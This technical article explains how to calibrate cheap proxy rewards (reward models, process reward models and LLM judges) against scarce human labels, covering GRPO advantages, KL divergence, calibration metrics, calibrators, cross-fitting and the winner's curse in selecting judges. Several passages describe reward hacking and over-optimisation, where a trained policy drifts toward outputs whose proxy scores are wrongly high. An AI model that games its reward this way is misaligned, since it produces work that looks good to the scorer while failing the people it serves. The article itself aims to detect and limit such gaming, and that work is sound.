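# Calibrating dense proxy rewards to sparse true outcomes without overfitting the calibration labels

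## Cheap scores, rare outcomes and the labels that connect them

Calibrating a proxy reward means using a small number of known results to correct an easily computed score that exists for every case. People need to do this when they train or grade AI systems on work whose quality is hard to establish. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records. It wants summaries that a clinician who has read the full record would approve, but it can get only a few hundred clinicians' verdicts, and training may take millions of scores. So the hospital has a second model score the summaries, and uses the clinicians' verdicts to find out how far to trust those scores. The clinician's verdict is the true outcome, the second model's score is the proxy, and the few hundred summaries that have both form the calibration set.

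A correction fitted to a few hundred cases can easily overfit, meaning that it works well on those cases but badly on the next thousand summaries.

### How a score changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. For any prompt, it therefore defines a probability distribution over whole outputs, called the policy in reinforcement learning.

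In each round of training, the policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights. The updated model then writes new outputs for the next round. Outputs drawn from the current policy in this way are called on-policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the adjustment as a product of two factors: the direction that would move the weights to make the output more likely, and a number for how good the output was. A positive number makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. No one has to supply a model answer, so the number is the only guidance in training, and any error in it also affects the weights.

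The training loop requires a great many scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each, so one pass through the questions would produce some 9.2 million outputs to score. In mathematics, a program can often compare the final answer with a known one. Most tasks have no such program, and no panel of experts will read nine million summaries. Grading finished models takes fewer scores but presents the same problem, since testing twenty versions of a model on a thousand prompts produces 20,000 outputs.

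### Three kinds of proxy

A reward model is trained to score whole outputs. Usually, annotators pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and training pushes the preferred output's score above the other's. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that output 1 beats output 2 as 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. A one-point gap corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. When a chatbot replies to someone who asks how to sleep better, the reward model's score reflects what paid annotators prefer. The score is a proxy for a more distant true outcome, which is whether the reply helps the person who asked.

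Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that training on pairs does not require absolute scores. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so 3 and 2 work as well as 103 and 102. A raw score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning until someone fits a calibrator, a function that maps raw scores to corrected ones. Ideally, about 80% of the cases with a corrected score of 0.8 turn out well. Other reward models learn from right-or-wrong labels, and their output is already an estimated probability that the answer is correct, though the estimate may be poor.

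A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a solution. Consider a problem in which a £40 coat is 25% off and a 10% tax applies to the reduced price. The policy writes four steps: the discount is £10; the reduced price is £30; the tax is £4; the total is £34. The third step calculates the tax on the original price, so the final answer is £34 instead of £33. A PRM might score the steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.15 and 0.12. The true outcome is whether the final answer is right. The PRM's score for the whole solution depends on how the step scores are combined. Here, their mean is 0.56 and their minimum is 0.12. Some PRMs estimate whether a step is itself correct, while others estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from it, and Liu and colleagues warn that the two can differ.

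The third kind of proxy is a judge, a language model prompted to grade outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include "exactly five distinct artifacts", a different culture and period for each, and engaging language. The true outcome would be something like a curator's decision to use the list. A judge needs no training, which makes it the quickest proxy to set up, but its scores miss whatever the rubric leaves out. None of the ten criteria requires the artifacts to be obscure, so a list of world-famous pieces with puzzling origins could satisfy them all and still be useless to the curator.

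Proxies of all three kinds can give dense feedback, meaning a score for every output and in some cases for every step, but a large number of scores does not make them accurate. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Averaging many scores reduces noise but not bias, so a judge that overrates long answers will overrate them just as much after a million gradings. Only true outcomes can reveal this error, and the policy can exploit it. The result is reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises and the true outcome does not rise with it.

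### Why a reward at the end is often too little

Despite these faults, proxy scores are useful because true outcomes are expensive to collect and usually arrive only at the end of an output. If an output has T tokens, the reward is zero for every token before the last, and the reward at the last token reflects the whole output. The common algorithms then spread that reward evenly across the tokens. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that sets up a problem correctly but makes a mistake in its last step. Training penalises the good steps along with the bad one. A reliable score for each step would let training penalise only the bad step.

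A further difficulty comes from the algorithm in their title, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second large model to predict how much reward to expect, and credits an output for doing better than the prediction. GRPO does without that model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the benchmark. The credit for output i, called its advantage, is

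Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

With a reward only at the end, every token in the output receives this same advantage. Now take a group of four outputs of which only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The deviations from the mean are 0.75 for the correct output and −0.25 for each of the others. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing gives advantages of 1.73 and three times −0.58. (Some implementations divide the sum of squares by three instead of four, which makes the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. In a group this small the convention matters, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.)

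If all four outputs are wrong, the mean, the deviations and the standard deviation are all 0, so the formula becomes 0/0. The usual convention, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) states explicitly, is to set the advantage to zero. Other implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which gives the same result. The group then contributes nothing to learning, even if one of the outputs was nearly right. The same is true of a group in which every output is right.

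| Output | Reward, one correct | Advantage | Reward, all wrong | Advantage | Proxy score, all wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.07 |

On hard questions this happens most of the time. If the policy solves a question with probability p, all G independent outputs in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. When p is 1%, that is 96% for a group of four and 53% for a group of 64. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies, including detecting such groups and sampling again, but resampling takes more computation and does little for a question the policy almost never solves.

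A dense proxy is another remedy, shown in the last two columns of the table. All four outputs are wrong, but a proxy scores them 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and learning resumes. Whether the policy learns anything useful depends on whether the first wrong answer really was better than the fourth. Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.43, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38 would produce exactly the same four advantages, so a proxy that barely separates the outputs pushes the policy as hard as one that separates them widely. Some variants drop the division because, as Lambert explains, it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

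The same arithmetic limits what calibration can do for GRPO. Adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages as they were. A correction affects training only if it changes the order of the outputs within a group or their relative spacing. (With a PRM, the version in *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward.)

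### Best-of-n selection and KL divergence

Best-of-n selection uses a proxy without training anything. The policy writes n outputs, the proxy scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Calibration is more limited here than in GRPO, because a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot change which output is selected. To help, a correction has to reorder the outputs, for instance by lowering the scores of long answers that the proxy overrates.

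Both methods move the system's outputs away from what the starting model would have written, and researchers measure how far with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a new distribution P and a starting distribution Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and training raises the first to 0.9. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Had the first answer started at 0.01, the same end point would lie 3.8 away. The measure thus grows fastest when the new policy favours outputs that the old one hardly ever produced. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone but still has a divergence. If the proxy prefers the first of the two even-odds answers, picking the better of two samples delivers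 it three times in four, at a divergence of 0.13.

Training usually penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model. The optimiser maximises the expected reward minus β × KL, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its start. When every output in a GRPO group gets the same reward, only the penalty contributes to that group's gradient. If the labelled outputs came from the starting model, the KL divergence also gives a rough measure of distribution shift for calibration, which is the difference between the labelled cases and the cases the proxy is now scoring.

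### Dividing the labels

The usual way to avoid overfitting is to split the labelled cases into three parts. The first is for fitting the parameters of the proxy or its calibrator. The second is for choosing between finished candidates, such as two judges, five rubrics or a dozen saved versions of a reward model. The third, the test set, is for estimating how well the chosen candidate does after every choice has been made. Only the test set is fully held out, because it plays no role in fitting or choosing.

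When labels are few, holding some out for a final test makes that test imprecise, so it is tempting to use the same labels twice. Suppose a judge agrees with the clinicians on 80% of 300 random cases. The 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way. If the hospital keeps only 75 of those cases for the final test, the margin doubles to about 9 points, which is wider than many of the differences between judges worth detecting.

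All outputs for one prompt also belong in the same part of the split, because otherwise the test set contains near-copies of the fitting set. Lambert describes a related problem with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Annotators ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and the developers took every pair as a comparison. Comparisons that share a prompt are highly correlated, and the reward model overfit when the developers shuffled them into the data as though they were independent.

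A calibration set can be overfitted in three ways:

- The correction is so flexible that it reproduces accidents of the particular labelled cases.
- Someone compares many evaluators or settings on the same labels and keeps the winner, whose lead is partly luck.
- The policy, trained against the corrected proxy, moves to outputs whose scores are wrong and which the labels missed, because labels drawn from the starting model seldom land on them, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) illustrates.

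A sound split protects against the first two, but the third is harder to classify. Lambert would call it over-optimisation, as distinct from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised one improves on the proxy, which doesn't fully match the goal. The distinction is less clear with a corrected proxy, because the correction can hold on every new output from the starting model, pass its final test, and still fail once the policy has changed. If a flaw in the proxy shows up in one output in a thousand, there is about a three in four chance that 300 labels will miss it entirely. If the proxy overrates those outputs, reinforcement learning will make them more common.

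## What calibration means and how to fit it from few labels

A calibrated score can be read as a probability: 0.8 means an 80% chance of a good outcome. With y = 1 for a good outcome and y = 0 for a bad one, the condition is

P(y = 1 | score = p) = p for every score p.

The condition refers to a stated distribution of cases. A score that meets it on one model's outputs may fail it on another's.

### Brier score, log loss and expected calibration error

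The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over the labelled cases. Log loss is the average over the same cases of −ln p for good outcomes and −ln(1 − p) for bad ones. If cases of some kind succeed at a rate q, the expected loss under either measure is lowest when the score is q, so exaggerated scores do worse on average. The two measures differ mainly in how heavily they penalise confident errors. If a judge scores a summary 0.99 and the clinician rejects it, the Brier loss for that case is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss is 4.6. If the score were exactly 1, the log loss would be infinite.

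Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. It sorts the cases into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and compares each bin's average score with the share of its cases that turned out well:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share of good outcomes in bin b − average score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose half of the hospital's summaries cover simple records and half cover complicated ones. Clinicians approve 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, so the overall approval rate (the base rate) is 60%. The table compares three judges and includes each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen approved summary above a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half.

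| Judge | Score, simple records | Score, complicated records | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Harsh | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The constant judge has no calibration error, but nobody could use it to decide which summaries a clinician should check. The calibrated judge has the best Brier score and log loss, because both metrics measure how well a judge separates good cases from bad ones as well as whether its scores are at the right level. The harsh judge separates the cases just as well, but its Brier score is slightly worse than the constant judge's. A calibrator that maps 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 would turn the harsh judge into the calibrated one. No calibrator could do the same for the constant judge, because it gives every case the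 same score, and a calibrator can only map that score to one new value.

ECE is also biased upward in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated judge has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is tested on 300 labels in ten bins of 30, its expected ECE is about 0.06, although the true value is zero. Chance alone puts each bin's success rate a few points off, and ECE counts every gap as positive, so the gaps do not cancel. Small differences in ECE between calibrators fitted and tested on a few hundred labels therefore mean little.

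### Correct order, correct average, correct probability

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) describes a worker with paralegal experience who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means acceptable. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge's order matches the worker's exactly, but the judge accepts none of the summaries and the worker accepts three. More generally, multiplying all the scores within a task by a positive number and adding a constant preserves their order. Both numbers can be different for each task, so the task averages can take any value without changing the order within any task.

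How much calibration matters depends on how the reward is used. Best-of-n selection needs only the order of the outputs for one prompt, mainly near the top. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n. Reporting an approval rate needs only a correct average. A threshold decision needs correct probabilities, at least near the threshold. If releasing a bad summary costs the hospital 20 times as much as having a clinician check one, it should release a summary unchecked only when the chance of approval exceeds 95%. An error that turns 0.90 into 0.96 would then release a summary that should have been checked, while one that turns 0.2 into 0.4 would not change the decision.

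Measures pooled over many prompts can hide whether a judge can rank responses to the same prompt, which is the property that matters. The calibrated judge in the table has an AUC of 0.81 entirely because it separates simple records from complicated ones. If the policy writes eight summaries of one record, the judge gives all eight the same score, and best-of-n picks one at random. The judge would still help the hospital decide which records need a clinician's attention.

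Lyu and Thompson looked for such gaps in real judges. They compared 33 configurations, each a model with a particular prompt or training, against 4,501 ratings by workers with experience in the relevant occupations. Every configuration did better than chance at ordering pairs of responses to the same task, and 25 scored at least 60%. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable. The share that the judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0%, for Claude Opus 4.7, to 97.9%, for a Llama model that gave almost every response the same score. Opus and a fine-tuned Qwen model ordered pairs about equally well (59.5% and 59.6%), although their average ratings were 4.4 points apart.

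A correct average did not guarantee a correct acceptance rate either. GPT-OSS-120B's mean rating was only 0.12 points above the workers', but its ratings bunched around the cut-off and it accepted 78.4% of the responses. Lyu and Thompson then split the tasks in half 1,000 times, chose a judge on one half and tested it on the other. When they chose the judge that ordered pairs best, its acceptance rate was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Choosing by the acceptance rate itself cut that error to 5.8 points and made the ordering only slightly worse. Choosing by the average rating gave the largest error, 17.3 points. Each response had only one worker's rating, so worker error may explain many of the individual disagreements. But random errors of that kind largely cancel in an average over thousands of ratings, so they cannot explain a gap of several points between a judge's mean and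 the workers'.

### What reinforcement learning takes from a score

GRPO ignores much of what calibration corrects, because its advantages stay the same when a correction shifts or stretches all the rewards in a group together. To see why, replace every reward r by ar + b, with a positive. If the old mean was m and the old standard deviation s, the new ones are am + b and as. The new advantage is

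(arᵢ + b − am − b) / (as) = (rᵢ − m) / s,

which is the old advantage. Both a and b can differ from prompt to prompt, so this is the same transformation that Lyu and Thompson used to move task averages around. A judge that is uniformly three points too harsh gives a badly wrong approval rate and trains the policy exactly as a corrected one would.

The invariance fails in variants of GRPO that drop the division, where the factor *a* scales every update. It also fails when the proxy is added to another reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to repair software. The reward was the proxy score, plus 1 if the repair passed its tests. Because the proxy ran from 0 to 1, a repair that passed could never earn less than one that failed. If the proxy had run from 0 to 5, a failed repair could have earned more than one that passed.

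Razin and colleagues studied how the spread of a proxy's scores affects training speed. They measure spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy's score over the outputs that the current policy writes for a prompt. When a proxy gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the expected reward hardly changes as the weights change, so the gradient is close to zero. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If a correction shrinks every gap between scores tenfold, V falls a hundredfold and this minimum time grows about 4.6-fold.

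An accurate proxy can therefore train a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues show this for a simplified policy in which every possible output has its own adjustable weight. They construct a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, and an almost wholly inaccurate one that produces it quickly. Training with the accurate model is slow because it gives the likely outputs nearly equal rewards, even though it ranks everything correctly. The inaccurate model happens to give one good output a much higher reward than everything else.

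Their experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and used a strong existing reward model in place of the true outcome. They built five proxies from different mixtures of training data, and a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11, while the other five ordered only 59% to 66% of on-policy pairs correctly and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The compressed proxy raised the true reward markedly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations rest on only six reward models, so the exact values should be treated with caution. The ranking of the proxies also depends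 on how long training lasts, because with enough training the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect proxies and could fall.

The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others in its group. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would undo a uniform shrinking of the scores. This difference matters when calibrating a weak proxy. The variance of a calibrated score equals the outcome's variance multiplied by the share of it that the score explains, so calibrating an uninformative proxy pulls its scores towards the base rate. RLOO's updates are therefore small, while GRPO scales the remaining differences back up.

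Shum and colleagues compared two proxy models that read an agent's attempt at a software repair and estimated the chance that it had worked. Used to pick the best of several attempts, the two improved results by similar amounts, 4.7% and 4.5%. In reinforcement learning, training was steady with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other. The successful proxy's AUC was 0.095 higher and its ECE was about a third as large. Shum and colleagues conclude that both ranking and calibration matter in training, but the comparison cannot separate their effects, because the worse proxy was worse on both. Their main training runs used GSPO, a relative of GRPO with the same normalised advantages, under which a uniform shift or stretch in the scores would do no harm. Poor ranking or uneven spacing between the scores is therefore the more likely cause of the collapse.

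### Four calibrators

Most calibrators convert the raw score p to its logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which can be any real number, and then convert the result back to a probability with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A reward model's unbounded score can serve as z directly.

| Calibrator | Corrected score | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | 2 |
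| Beta calibration | σ(a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c) | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | The best-fitting function that never decreases | Up to one level per distinct score |

Temperature scaling moves scores either away from 0.5 or toward it. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. A score of 0.5 stays the same for any T, so temperature scaling cannot correct the harsh judge, whose scores of 0.5 should be 0.9. Platt scaling adds a shift and can correct this judge exactly, with a = 1.39 and b = 2.20.

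Beta calibration, as given in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), can correct the two ends of the scale differently. This helps when, for example, a judge's low scores are reliable but its high scores are inflated. Setting b = −a reduces it to Platt scaling, and a = 1, b = −1, c = 0 leaves every score unchanged. The usual way to fit any of these three methods is to choose the parameters that minimise log loss on the calibration set. Li adds a penalty for moving the parameters away from the values that leave scores unchanged, so that a handful of labels cannot move the curve far.

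Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of success. It chooses the non-decreasing function g that minimises Σ (g(sᵢ) − yᵢ)², where sᵢ is the raw score of case i and yᵢ is its label. The fitting algorithm sorts the cases by score and starts with each label as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges their cases into a block and uses the average of the block's labels as the new estimate. It repeats this until no estimate is higher than the next.

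If five cases have scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the only pair out of order is 0.4, which succeeded, and 0.5, which failed. Averaging their two labels gives fitted values of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The calibrator then gives every score from 0.7 upwards a probability of 1, based on two labels. If the real success rate in that region were only 50%, both cases would still succeed one time in four. The first failure there would make the log loss infinite. Many implementations avoid this by clipping the results, say to between 0.001 and 0.999, but 0.999 is hardly more justified than 1. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the two real labels would give a more sensible 0.75.

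The flat stretches also remove training signal. If a group of four outputs has raw scores of 0.42, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.50, this calibration maps all four to 0.5, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same happens to any group whose scores all lie above 0.7, where a good policy's outputs tend to be. In a group with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the advantages change from 1.43, 0.39, −0.65 and −1.17 to 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the policy no longer learns to prefer the best output to the second best.

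Losing that signal is good if the differences were noise, but here the only evidence for giving 0.4 and 0.5 the same score is one success and one failure in the wrong order. Adding a small fraction of the raw score would break the ties, but GRPO would scale the small differences back up. If the four tied outputs receive 0.5 plus a hundredth of their raw scores, dividing by the standard deviation restores exactly the advantages that the raw scores would have produced. Temperature and Platt scaling with a positive slope create no ties, so they preserve the ranking and change only the spacing.

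### How many labels each one needs

Researchers often fit calibrators on far more data than a hospital could collect. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of language models' confidence across many languages, used 15,000 examples from one benchmark and 12,000 from another. Several more recent papers study much smaller sets.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a separate calibrator for each of several groups of decisions, aiming to bring the average ECE on held-out cases below 65% of the published model's. Temperature scaling needed 10 labels per group, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40, and isotonic regression 80. Histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. Temperature scaling stopped improving after it reached the target, and Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels per group. At 320 labels per group, the error was 0.046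 for Platt scaling and 0.078 for temperature scaling. A user with eight groups would need 640 labels in total for isotonic regression to reach the target.

Choosing a calibrator involves the usual trade-off between bias and variance. A calibrator with one parameter needs few labels to fit, but it may fit the wrong correction because the true one may not have that form. A flexible calibrator can match almost any correction but needs labels across the full range of scores. When the raw scores are distorted irregularly, the flexible method can do better even with few labels. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, isotonic regression often gave the largest reduction in ECE. Fifty examples were enough for a substantial improvement across the study's datasets with either isotonic regression or Platt scaling.

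When a judge gives ratings from 1 to 5, the calibrator also has to estimate a probability for each rating. *CORDIAL* (2026) compared nine methods for this on four benchmarks, with 5 to 100 labels. With 20 labels, two flexible methods put the predictions for some adjacent ratings clearly in the wrong order in roughly half to four-fifths of fits, depending on the benchmark. The paper's own method, which builds the order of the ratings into the model, made that error in at most 10% of fits. It also had the lowest log loss at every number of labels tested, and with 20 labels it matched one of the flexible methods with 79 to 132. Part of its advantage came from averaging over all the corrections compatible with the labels instead of using only the most likely one. This averaging helped with ten labels or fewer and made no difference with 100 or more.

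More labels eventually stop helping, often because the remaining error comes from the judge. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 calibration methods on five datasets of human ratings. For methods fitted in one go, using all the available labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the average held-out error by only 4.3%. Most methods improved on the raw judge, but the rank correlation between judge and human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. An increasing function cannot reorder the cases, so it does not correct the part of the error that comes from poor ordering. A single curve also cannot correct a judge that is too harsh under one rubric and too lenient under another, and no method did well with any number of labels on a dataset whose rubric changes from item to item.

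Quantile matching, which did best overall in those tests, has a weakness that the tests' measures partly hide. It gives a case at the judge's 70th percentile the rating at the humans' 70th percentile, and does the same at every other percentile. The corrected ratings then have almost the same distribution as the human ones, so their average and acceptance rate are accurate. But this would also be true of a judge that scored at random, even though its corrected ratings would contain no information about any particular case. For a threshold decision, the hospital needs a method that moves an uninformative judge's scores towards the base rate, as Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression do. Temperature scaling can move them only towards 0.5.

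With a few dozen labels, Platt scaling with a penalty on large corrections is a reasonable default. Temperature scaling is even safer if the judge is overconfident in both directions but otherwise roughly right. Isotonic regression becomes a good option with a few hundred labels, if some of them fall in the score range used for decisions or training.

### Testing a calibrator on the labels that fitted it

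A calibrator almost always looks good on its own calibration set. In the five-case example, the raw scores have a Brier score of 0.15, and the isotonic fit lowers this to 0.10. The fit's calibration error on those cases is exactly zero, because each fitted value is the average label of the cases assigned that value.

Cross-fitting gives a fairer test without permanently setting any labels aside. We divide the calibration set into, say, five parts, or folds, fit the calibrator on four of them, and use it to correct the scores in the fifth. We repeat this until we have corrected the scores in every fold. Each case then has a corrected score from a calibrator fitted without its label. With only five cases, each can be its own fold. In the last column below, we interpolate linearly between fitted scores and use the nearest fitted value outside their range.

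| Raw score | Label | Fitted on all five cases | Fitted without this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the failure at 0.5, the remaining labels are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the calibrator maps a score of 0.5 to a success probability of 1. Without the success at 0.4, it maps 0.4 to a probability of 0. The cross-fitted Brier score is 0.46, three times that of the raw scores and worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time. The log loss is infinite. Five cases are an extreme example, but the in-sample figure also understates the error with 300.

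After the test, the usual practice is to fit the final calibrator on all the labels. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) did this with 330 scores from a panel of medical experts. It fitted a separate isotonic regression for each of three AI judges on each of four criteria, tested them with five-fold cross-validation, and then refitted them on the full set. After calibration, the judges' scores matched the experts' on average. The paper notes that this was true by construction, because isotonic regression preserves the average of the labels it was fitted on. The averages would have matched even if the judges had scored at random. Lyu and Thompson likewise warn that anyone who estimates a judge's remaining error from the cases used to fit its isotonic correction will find an average error of zero and conclude that the judge is far more useful than it is.

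All outputs for one prompt belong in the same fold; Lyu and Thompson grouped theirs by task. Cross-fitting guards against overfitting only in the steps that are repeated for each fold. If someone tries six calibrators and reports the best cross-fitted result, that result will be somewhat too good because the same labels were used to choose the calibrator.

### A constant as the control

Lyu and Thompson's calibration results show why any such test should include a comparison with a constant prediction. They applied cross-fitted isotonic regression to the judges' ratings, which reduced the average error to at most 0.003 points for every judge with near-complete data. Yet the calibrated ratings explained at most 8.5% of the variance in the workers' individual ratings. The standard deviation of the remaining error was 1.85 points, against 1.94 for always predicting the workers' mean rating.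 Some of the variance in the workers' ratings is disagreement that no judge could predict, so 8.5% understates how well the judges track response quality, but one rating per response is too few to tell by how much.

The acceptance rate was harder to recover. Counting the calibrated ratings of 7 or more left a median error of 10.7 percentage points, because calibration had pulled the ratings towards the average, which lay almost exactly at the cut-off. Lyu and Thompson then calibrated the judges to predict the probability of acceptance directly, and the error in the overall rate fell to 0.1 points or less. But a constant equal to the acceptance rate in the other folds, which used no judge, did just as well, so the judge had added nothing to the estimate beyond what the labels supplied. To show that a judge is useful, one must show that it can distinguish between individual cases, for example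 by achieving a lower Brier score than the constant.

The same check raises doubts about Li's experiments. Li argues that anyone with calibration labels should keep all their judges instead of only the most accurate ones. The supporting theory is sound. If each judge's reliability is known, adding a judge can never raise the lowest achievable Brier score or log loss, and a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70%, because one can reverse its votes.

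The experimental results are harder to accept. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers with one objectively correct answer in each, the judges' majority vote was right 70.4% of the time. After beta calibration, it was right on 100% of held-out pairs. The calibrator's only input is the share of judges that voted each way. Reaching 100% would require identifying which majorities were mistaken, and the vote share alone could not do that so reliably.

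This result would follow if the correct answer were labelled 1 in nearly every pair, because a calibrator could then ignore the judges and always predict 1. Li doesn't report what share of the labels are 1. The held-out loss of isotonic regression also suggests this explanation. It fell to the lowest value that clipping allows, which Li attributes to memorising the calibration set. But memorising would increase the loss on new pairs, whereas labels that hardly vary would bring it close to zero. Comparing the judges with a constant fitted on the same labels would show whether they improve the predictions. Unless they do, Li's comparisons give no reason to prefer a full panel to a selected one.

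## Choosing among many evaluators on the same labels

Someone who tries many judges on the calibration set and keeps the best one can overfit the labels without fitting any parameters. Suppose the hospital tests 50 judges on 100 labelled summaries, and each judge would agree with the hospital's clinicians on exactly 75% of all summaries. The standard error of each judge's measured agreement is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best judge's measured agreement should be about 85%. On new summaries, it will still agree with the clinicians only 75% of the time.

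The table shows how far the winning judge's measured agreement exceeds its true agreement on average, in percentage points, when every judge's true agreement is 75%.

| Judges compared | 100 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 4.2 |

Real judges are not independent, because many run on the same few models and make mistakes on the same summaries. Suppose the errors in any two judges' measured agreement have a correlation of ρ. Each error then has a shared part and an individual part. An unusually easy set of summaries raises every judge's score without affecting which one wins, so only the individual part inflates the winner's score, and the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 50 judges and 100 labels, it falls from 9.7 points to 6.9 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 3.1 at 0.9. A correlation of 0.9 is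 very high, though. It means that any two judges differ in whether they match the clinician on only about four summaries in 100.

Judges also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a standard formula for the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate: s² / (s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e is the standard deviation of their individual errors. If the 50 judges' true agreement varies with a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are independent, the share is 18%. The top-scoring judge should then agree with about 86% of these labels, but its true agreement rate should be about 77%. Picking that judge is still the hospital's best choice given these labels, but 86% is too high a forecast of its future agreement.

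### Prompts, rubrics, weights and checkpoints

The number of candidates grows quickly in ordinary work. Four models, ten prompts and three cut-offs for an acceptable summary give 120 possible judges. If the hospital can keep or drop any of ten criteria, there are 1,023 possible rubrics. A reward that is a weighted sum of three proxies, with weights that sum to 1 and move in steps of 0.1, has 66 versions. Neighbouring versions score almost identically, so they count as far fewer than 66 independent tries. Checkpoints saved while training a reward model are candidates too. If agreement with the clinicians peaks at the twelfth of 20 checkpoints, part of that peak is probably luck.

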